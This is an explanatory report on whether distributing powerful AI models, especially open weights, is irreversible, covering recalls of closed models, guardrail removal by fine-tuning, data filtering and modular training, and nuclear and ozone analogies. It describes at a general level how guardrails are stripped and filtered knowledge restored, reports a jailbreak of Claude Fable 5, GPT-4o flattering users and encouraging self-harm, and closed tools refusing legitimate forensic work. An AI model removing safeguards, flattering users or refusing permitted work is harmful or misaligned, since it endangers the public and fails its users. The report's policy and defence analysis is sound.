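# The irreversibility of distributing powerful AI widely, and its effects on later control, cooperation and competition

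## What it means to distribute an AI capability, and the argument against doing so widely

Distributing an AI capability means giving more people, companies or governments access to it. A capability is something an artificial intelligence system can do, such as write software, find weak points in other people's software or predict how a protein folds. Developers distribute capabilities on purpose when they sell a service or publish a model, but capabilities also spread without their consent. One argument in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct and limit AI systems, is that spreading a powerful capability widely cannot be undone, so those who have it should wait before sharing it. Opponents reply that concentrating power in a few companies or states is also dangerous and may be just as hard to undo.

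### Weights, open models and closed models

A modern AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the long and expensive computation that sets these weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) consider access to the weights most important for governance, because whoever has them can use the model for a new purpose.

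With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests to computers run by the developer or its partners. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, works this way. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, he said, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home".

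An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one, which in the strict sense must also include the code and enough information about the training data for others to repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that standard and found that none included the recipe for its training data. People who download such a model can run and modify it, but they could not recreate it from scratch.

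Running a model takes compute, meaning chips and time on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, of which some 104 billion are active at a time, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At one byte per weight, the file would take up about 2.8 terabytes, many times the working memory of a personal computer. A free download is therefore of little direct use to someone without a rack of specialised machines or the money to rent one. Training such a model takes far more compute than running it.

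Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, as the base for its own closed coding model (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

Fine-tuning also affects guardrails, the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Guardrails can be separated from the model's abilities. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is on sale to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for defensive or medical research must apply. Anthropic can decide who gets which version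 because the model is closed, but anyone who holds open weights can fine-tune the guardrails away. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes that standard tests often failed to flag.

### How a capability reaches more actors

Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more actors, happens by at least six routes. They differ in who decides and whether anyone can end access afterwards.

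| Route | Who decides | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service | The provider | The provider, or a government with authority over it |
| Published weights | The developer, once | Nobody, after others have copies |
| Published method | The researchers or their employer | Nobody, though readers still need compute, data and skill |
| Theft of weights | The thief; the developer decides only how well to guard them | Nobody with any certainty, since copies can stay hidden |
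| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Whoever collects the outputs | The provider can stop further collection but cannot recall what others already have |
| Independent development | The second developer | That developer, its government, or states that control its supply of chips |

A paid service is the easiest of these to stop. CBS News reports that Anthropic could ban accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that might support work on biological weapons. Governments can act on a larger scale, and their directives had forced earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Even then, a customer who loses access keeps the software, designs or text already produced with the service.

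Published weights usually come with a licence, which gives the developer grounds to sue anyone who breaks it but doesn't delete their copies. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and its main conditions apply to large businesses. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement.

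A developer's main chance to control what a model can do comes before publication. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use. The company says the published version solves 81 percent of the problems in one hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 percent for the unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and Moonshot could not increase it once the weights were out.

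Others can acquire a capability through theft, distillation or independent development without the consent of whoever had it first, which limits what restraint can achieve. If a company declines to publish its weights, a rival may still reach the same level some months later and publish its own.

### Use, possession and the ability to build

"Spreading AI" may mean letting more people use a capability, possess the model, or build a better one. Each can happen without the others, and they differ in how hard they are to reverse.

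Using a model without possessing its weights is by far the most common form of access. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report that Uren summarises. Customers of such a service don't hold the weights, so the host can cut them off, just as Anthropic can cut off its own customers. But they can then turn to another host or buy machines to run the model themselves, so no single party can end the use of a model that many possess.

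The largest models are much less widely held. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) gives figures from Hugging Face, the main site on which developers publish open models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. This offers only limited reassurance about reversibility, because one copy outside anyone's control can be copied any number of times, and small models keep improving.

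The ability to build a better model is the rarest of all, and takes compute, data, methods and experienced staff. A company can have a large model without having built one itself. The same Hugging Face figures show that most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or converted to run on particular chips. Only a few American developers, including Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, published original models of that size in the period.

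The line between possessing a model and being able to build one is blurred, because having a model's weights gives a developer a head start on building another. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its predecessor, Kimi K3, a much larger amount of further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. Anyone else with K3's weights and enough compute could attempt something similar. How much the weights help depends on how much of a model's strength comes from the original training and how much from what developers add afterwards.

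How far the argument against wide distribution applies depends partly on whether people gain the ability to use powerful AI or to build it. A criminal who wants help with an attack only needs to use an AI system, preferably one without guardrails. Competition to build stronger systems involves only those who can build them, a small group even when millions of people use the results.

### Who holds what at the end of 2026

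The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, consists of models from a few American companies that do not release the weights of their best models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, more recently, Meta. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta took all ten of the top overall places on Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, for the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked 22nd. The votes measure users' preferences, which are not quite the same as capability, and K3.1 Pro ranked below the older K3 even though Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro the stronger model.

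Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, and many of the strongest are Chinese. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai as developers that have expanded their reach by releasing open weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, came out on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reported that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for web-interface coding, the first Chinese model to do so. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights of K3.1 Pro followed in early November. On 1 December Amazon unveiled Ergo, an American open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights.

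Hugging Face estimates that open models take two to five months to match a closed model's score on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). But the gap varies a good deal with the test. When Amazon (2026) ran several models on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of the tasks, beating both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of the training of its model Ergo, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Astra 80.8, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon chose those tasks and has a product to sell, so Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro deserves some doubt. Amazon had less reason to exaggerate the 15 to 20 points by which the closed models beat Ergo, and those results suggest that scores on well-known tests make open models look closer to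 the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work.

### The argument in six premises

The argument against wide distribution concerns capabilities powerful enough to do grave harm or shift the balance of power between groups or states. Its conclusion is that whoever holds such a capability should not, for now, distribute it in a form that nobody can withdraw. The argument rests on six premises.

1. Wide distribution cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The premise is false if developers or governments can withdraw a capability that has spread, or disable its dangerous part, at an acceptable cost and soon enough to matter.

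2. Holders can put distribution off for a useful time. Özcan and colleagues also supply the main reason for doubt: one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. The premise is false if rivals, thieves or imitators reach the same capability so quickly that restraint buys no time in which anyone could act.

3. People will learn something worth knowing in that time, for instance whether a model gives real help to weapon-makers, or how to build guardrails that survive fine-tuning. The premise is false if the important lessons come only from wide use, or if nobody does the work while the capability stays scarce.

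4. More holders make steering and coordination harder. Steering means changing how a capability is used or developed once it exists; coordination means that several actors keep to a joint course that each would be tempted to leave. The premise is false if the additional holders are too weak to affect the outcome, or if laws and control over chips work as well on fifty holders as on five.

5. Competition among the holders leads to steps that harm them all together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals, a passage that Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, which raises the possibility that two competitors are sufficient for a race. The premise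 is false if competition rewards care, or if the harmful steps would come just as readily with very few holders.

6. Keeping the capability in few hands is not itself as bad or as irreversible as spreading it. The premise is false if the few could use their lead to entrench themselves so firmly that nobody could later remove or restrain them.

The premises depend on one another. Irreversibility alone settles little, since people rightly take irreversible steps whenever the benefit is clear enough. It becomes a reason to hold back only if delay is feasible and people could learn something in the meantime that might change the decision. The number of holders also matters more for some dangers than for others. If a capability lets one person cause a catastrophe, there is reason for caution even if all the other holders cooperate perfectly, so the premises about coordination and competition are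 hardly needed. The argument depends mainly on those premises when the danger comes from rivalry between companies or states.

Two of the premises are also in tension. Keeping a capability scarce for longer gives people more time to learn about it, but it also gives the holders more time to turn it into a lasting advantage. People may learn too little in a few weeks to justify the delay, while a delay of many years could bring about the concentration of power that the sixth premise has to rule out.

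## What can and cannot be taken back after a model is released

The first premise of the argument, that nobody can undo wide distribution, covers four things: whether copies of the model still exist, whether its guardrails still work, what it turns out to be able to do, and how much people use it. Someone who cannot reverse one of these may still be able to reverse another.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

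Published weights are an ordinary computer file. Anyone who downloads the file can easily copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. A site such as Hugging Face counts downloads from its own pages, but nobody keeps a list of the copies that people later make, pass to colleagues or upload elsewhere. The model also runs without a connection to its developer, even on a machine that is offline, so the developer cannot stop people from using it by closing their accounts or switching off a server.

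*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Removing the official file would make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would keep working.

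A developer cannot roll back an open-weight release but can slow its further spread by halting downloads, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. The paper also describes work on identifying models in circulation, for instance through hidden marks in the weights. People can defeat these methods with some effort. Even a reliable method would only help an investigator establish which model somebody had used, without removing the copy.

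### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Access to a closed model, by contrast, can be withdrawn after release, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a small number of vetted partners. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

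Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

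The suspension order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99 percent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. When Fable returned, all users received the new safeguard at once, and nobody could keep using the model without it. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the uncorrected one can keep using it.

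The recall was technically easy, but it had drawbacks. Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter complaining that the recall had taken the best models away from defenders. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable was shut down and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

Anthropic tested less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in this finding because it was contesting the order. If the finding is right, the capability that prompted the order was still available from several other suppliers after the model was withdrawn. A government can recall a closed model within hours, but how much this achieves depends on what else is available.

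### Why guardrails do not bind later holders

Some guardrails are filters that run outside the model, on the developer's servers, and check the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave these out. Other guardrails are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. This training changes how the model responds but removes little of its underlying knowledge, which is why a modest amount of further training can make that knowledge usable again. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it takes minutes and a few dozen examples to undo even training methods designed to resist tampering.

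In May 2026 the Financial Times tested how much skill it takes to remove a model's guardrails. Its journalists used a publicly available tool to remove those of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the report carried by the Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original refused. With Alice, an AI safety company, the Financial Times also tested models that others had altered, and these responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

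The download figure comes from the tool's creator and counts downloads, not users. The test is limited evidence of danger because it showed only that the models would answer, not whether their answers were correct or gave more help than a library would. The evidence of actual harm is clearer for images than for weapons. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

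Some people remove guardrails for good reasons. After the breach of Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, and The Next Web reports that investigators used GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. When a developer keeps control of the guardrails, users who are wrongly refused cannot remove them. With open weights they can, which is a real benefit, but the developer cannot give them that ability without also giving it to attackers.

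### Abilities that people draw out later

A release also distributes abilities that nobody has yet found in the model. Tests at release measure what people can get out of the model with the methods available then, and later methods may get more out of the same weights.

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two months later OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Few people outside the leading laboratories knew how to do this until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method. DeepSeek also used the output of its reasoning model to train smaller Llama models, which became much better at mathematics. In April 2025 Nvidia published a reasoning model made by compressing Llama 3.1 405B and training it further. When Meta tested the original in 2024, it could not have measured what the model would do after a kind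 of training that was not yet public. If the new training had exposed a dangerous ability, Meta could not have withdrawn the weights.

Such gains are possible because the original training gives a model many abilities, and later training mostly makes them usable. Tools have a similar effect. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still use it competently when a search engine supplies the text, and the tools that people can attach to an old model improve every year.

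The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors with full access fine-tune a model for harmful purposes before its release, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. But the auditors may miss an ability that someone with a better method later draws out. If the model is closed, the developer can repeat the test each year and restrict the model if the estimate changes.

An old model can gain only so much ability after its release. Retraining a large model takes compute and skill, and people who have both will usually prefer to start from the best model available. Undiscovered abilities therefore matter most while a published model is close to the frontier, and less once newer open models have passed it.

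### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

If guardrails can be removed because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer might try to keep the model from learning it. One method is data filtering, which means removing material on a dangerous subject before the original training. Someone who wants the missing ability must then teach it to the model, which should take more work than removing a refusal.

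O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known test of the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They trained one model on all the data. For others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. One version of this filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In a more selective version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

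The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about dual-use biology, which has both medical and military uses, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the dual-use knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid the other safeguards.

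Ten times as much resistance is less reassuring when the computing needed to overcome it is so cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone who already had suitable training text could reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues themselves concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, and that a person able to carry out the first hundred could almost certainly carry out the rest. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. The collection they used contains fairly harmless material, yet it and its test questions cost their makers over 200,000 dollars. A collection of truly dangerous instructions would require rarer expertise. The filter's protection therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing material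 is to obtain.

Protein data left out of a model's training is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from proteins' amino acid sequences and can predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish such models with open weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. The researchers trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. In the largest, filtering reduced the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins stayed about as accurate. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

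The loss also varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions hardly worsened for the family that includes influenza, perhaps because the model could infer what it needed from other proteins. A developer who looked only at the average could believe that the filter had removed an ability that was still largely there.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of models of up to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data. An ordinary model would have matched their largest filtered model in medicine with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.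 Both methods worked better as the models grew, which gives some grounds for optimism.

The factor of 7,000 measures how ignorant the model is, not how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to restore it, filtering proved about ten times as resistant as a leading method of removing knowledge after training, which is close to the result in *Deep Ignorance*. The resources needed to restore the knowledge do rise with model size, and in the protein models they rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion weights. But they started so low that they would have to rise much further to deter a well-funded group.

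### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a harmful ability depends on specific facts found in a small, recognisable part of the training data. Much of the biology that worries governments is of this kind. A model trained without any text about a particular laboratory procedure is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies, such as a readiness to insult people or go along with harmful requests, which require no special facts and have not been durably removed by filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

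Hacking is harder to separate from a model's other skills, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding of code as writing or repairing one. A developer who wants to sell a programming assistant cannot remove that understanding. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive work. A model can also learn to hack by practice, running attacks on a test machine and seeing whether they succeed, so removing texts about hacking blocks only one way of learning it.

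Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this account. Removing cybersecurity data from training lowered the model's security score only modestly, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* fell to chance on one form of the biology test. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ.

Even in biology, filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. The researchers note that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. This applies more to a single fact than to a long project in which the model has to combine many documents, and people increasingly use models for such projects. The effectiveness of filtering also depends on how a developer carries it out. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation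 of OpenAI's gpt-oss that found its filtering ineffective.

### Tamper-resistant and modular training

Researchers have also tried to train finished models so that people who later obtain them cannot easily change them. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up. A model trained this way fails to use dangerous text even when given it, which makes up for a weakness of filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with both protections withstood more kinds of attack than models with only one. None withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the dangerous text.

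Defences against tampering are hard to compare because researchers tend to choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A shared test should expose weak defences sooner, but it cannot prove that a defence will last, because later attackers may use methods it does not include. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome.

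Modular training lets a model learn dangerous material but confines it to parts that the developer can later remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model with 800 million weights and directed what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one specialised programming language into a separate module for each. Deleting a module left a model much like one that had never seen the corresponding data. A single training run could supply five versions of the model, with a fifth of the compute needed to train five models on filtered data. The method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

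Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When only half the training data was labeled, filtering left a model with as much of the unwanted ability as an ordinary model has after 85 percent of its training. With modules, the model had as much as an ordinary model has after 60 percent of its training, which is still a good deal.

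Before an open release, the developer would delete the dangerous modules, keeping the full model for vetted users. The developer can still publish a module later if it turns out to be safe, but nobody can withdraw one after it is released. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of an open release.

A more serious doubt is whether people could restore the missing ability. Roland and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what *Deep Ignorance* used, and they expect a larger attack would recover part of the ability. They also judged success by how well a model predicts text on a subject, so their results do not show whether a model without its cybersecurity module would be worse at breaking into computers. They accept that no method may be able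 to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

All these methods make misuse harder, and filtering does so more durably than the rest. That may be enough to stop someone with little skill or patience. None of them makes a release reversible, because the developer has to choose the protection before publication and cannot strengthen it after somebody finds a way around it.

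### What remains within reach

People can keep a released model forever, but they need computing power to do much with it. One person can rent enough machines to run a single copy of a large model for an afternoon. Serving it to millions of customers, or running thousands of copies day and night to find people to defraud, takes a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide. Much of the use of open-weight models already goes through commercial hosts, and governments can regulate those hosts or the supply of chips.

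The need for computing power limits some dangers far more than others. It hinders anything that requires a great many copies of a model running at once, such as mass fraud or large-scale automated hacking. It hardly limits a person who wants one piece of dangerous advice, or the use of small specialised models. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, for example, has 3 billion weights and would fit on a good home graphics card. The limit also weakens as chips become cheaper and people find ways to compress large models.

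A released model can also become less dangerous over time. If it can find flaws in widely used software, it becomes less useful to attackers as the makers repair those flaws, and newer models can help the makers find them first. A model that was alarming in its first month may be of little use against up-to-date systems two years later, though hospitals and small firms that never update their software remain exposed. Developers can also reduce the use of a harmful open model by replacing it with a safer version, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests, so that people have less reason to keep using the old one. This would not stop the minority who want the old model because it is harmful.

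The ageing of a released model gives the least protection where no rival or defender is improving in response. A recipe for a toxin, for example, works as well after ten years as on the first day. Better vaccines or tighter control of laboratory supplies can reduce the danger, but they take years to put in place. Meanwhile, new training methods and tools can make the old model more capable.

The first premise is therefore true of only part of what "distribution" covers. Once someone who is unwilling to delete the weights has downloaded them, no developer or government can ensure that no copies exist outside its control, or that the holders of those copies will leave the guardrails in place. The existence of the copies is irreversible, but the scale of their use can still be reduced, because it depends on compute, on hosts and on what the model can still achieve against newer systems. Irreversibility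 therefore matters more for harms that one person could cause with little compute, since a few hidden copies are enough, than for harms that require mass use, which can still be reduced after the release.

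## Whether technologies that had spread were ever taken back

Governments have ended the use of several technologies that had already spread. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and almost every country stopped using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But strong encryption and a stolen hacking tool called EternalBlue stayed in circulation. Comparing these four cases helps to show when the spread of a technology is irreversible.

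### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons, the standard example of a technology that nobody can uninvent, could be uninvented. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and learn by practice, such as how to ride a bicycle. If making nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge could die out with the last experienced designers. Later generations would still have the documents, but they would have to rediscover much of the skill.

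MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*. The article's evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

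Copying a nuclear bomb took years, even with a detailed design or experienced scientists. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to build one, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years, and its design differed from the American one it had meant to copy. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers took several years to master.

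MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs could not replace judgement formed through years of work and testing. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

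The two sociologists acknowledged that the time each country took is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every new nuclear power also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They gave three further reasons for caution. Later designers would know a bomb is possible, which saves them from giving up or pursuing dead ends. They could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. A group content with a crude weapon might also need less skill than a state that wants a modern arsenal.

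They therefore claimed only that losing tacit knowledge would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice it in time. Lasting disarmament would also require control over nuclear materials and governments that believed they were safer without the weapons. Ritchie (2023) develops the idea further in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating irreversible disarmament as the dismantling of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

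### Why the argument fails for weights but partly holds for training

Modern AI models learn from examples, so their weights hold abilities that nobody has written down, in a form that anyone can copy exactly. MacKenzie's book describes tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines, which was a reasonable view when programmers had to write that knowledge out as rules.

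A copied model also lasts better than a nuclear warhead. Warheads change as their radioactive material decays and technicians replace old parts, so a state needs people who can judge whether they are still safe and would work. A properly stored model file stays the same. Running a very large model takes some skill, but a user can leave that to a commercial host, whose staff don't need to know how to train one.

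Training a better model is closer to building a bomb, because much of the knowledge comes from practice. Published papers leave out many decisions about data, settings and what to do when a long training run goes wrong, and staff learn much of this by doing it. Most of the largest open models that American organisations published in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. This may be because few groups know how to make such a model from scratch, but a shortage of money and chips would explain it equally well. The need for compute makes it hard to tell how much a lack of know-how holds groups back, just as the need for uranium and plutonium does for the bomb.

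Knowing that something is possible helps AI developers, as it helped countries seeking nuclear weapons. Britain's first test, in 1952, weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. Other developers learned from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason at length worked well.

The skill of training AI systems could die out only if developers everywhere stopped for many years. For nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a gap of about two generations. If AI systems do more of the work of training their successors, some of the tacit knowledge will pass from people into model weights, so even a long pause would erase less of it.

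### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. The fullest inside account comes from Stumpf (1995), the official who chaired the committee in charge of dismantling them. The government had approved seven devices and completed six as a deterrent while Soviet-backed Cuban forces were in Angola, which borders Namibia, then under South African rule. By the end of the 1980s that threat had eased and South Africa was beginning political reform. Stumpf writes that the weapons had become superfluous and could even be a liability.

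President F. W. de Klerk ordered the end of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in writing on 26 February 1990. Dismantling began in July and was essentially finished by June 1991. On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. South Africa also said it had destroyed the drawings and computer software, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023).

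The government kept all this secret until March 1993. The first report by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, in September 1992, noted discrepancies in the uranium accounts but no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Destroying the records removed some explicit knowledge but made it harder for inspectors to establish how much material the country had produced. The inspectors confirmed the dismantling only in August 1994, according to South African History Online.

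Even at its peak, the programme could produce only one or two weapons a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. One government controlled every weapon and wanted to be rid of them. The case therefore shows that a holder can give up a dangerous technology, but it offers little guidance on how to make an unwilling holder do so.

### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

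Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were much more widespread. Households and firms around the world used them in refrigerators and aerosol cans and as solvents. The gases damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which took effect in 1989. CNN (2023) reported that their use had fallen by 99 percent.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 substances, according to the UN Environment Programme. Countries have phased out 99 percent of them, or about 1.8 million tonnes when each substance is weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Refrigerators stayed on sale because manufacturers had other gases to put in them. Many of these replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments added 18 of them to the treaty.

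Governments reversed the use of ozone-depleting chemicals fairly quickly, but nobody retrieved the gas already in the air. Its concentration is falling because it slowly breaks down and little new gas replaces it. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that the ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, nearly eighty years after governments signed the treaty.

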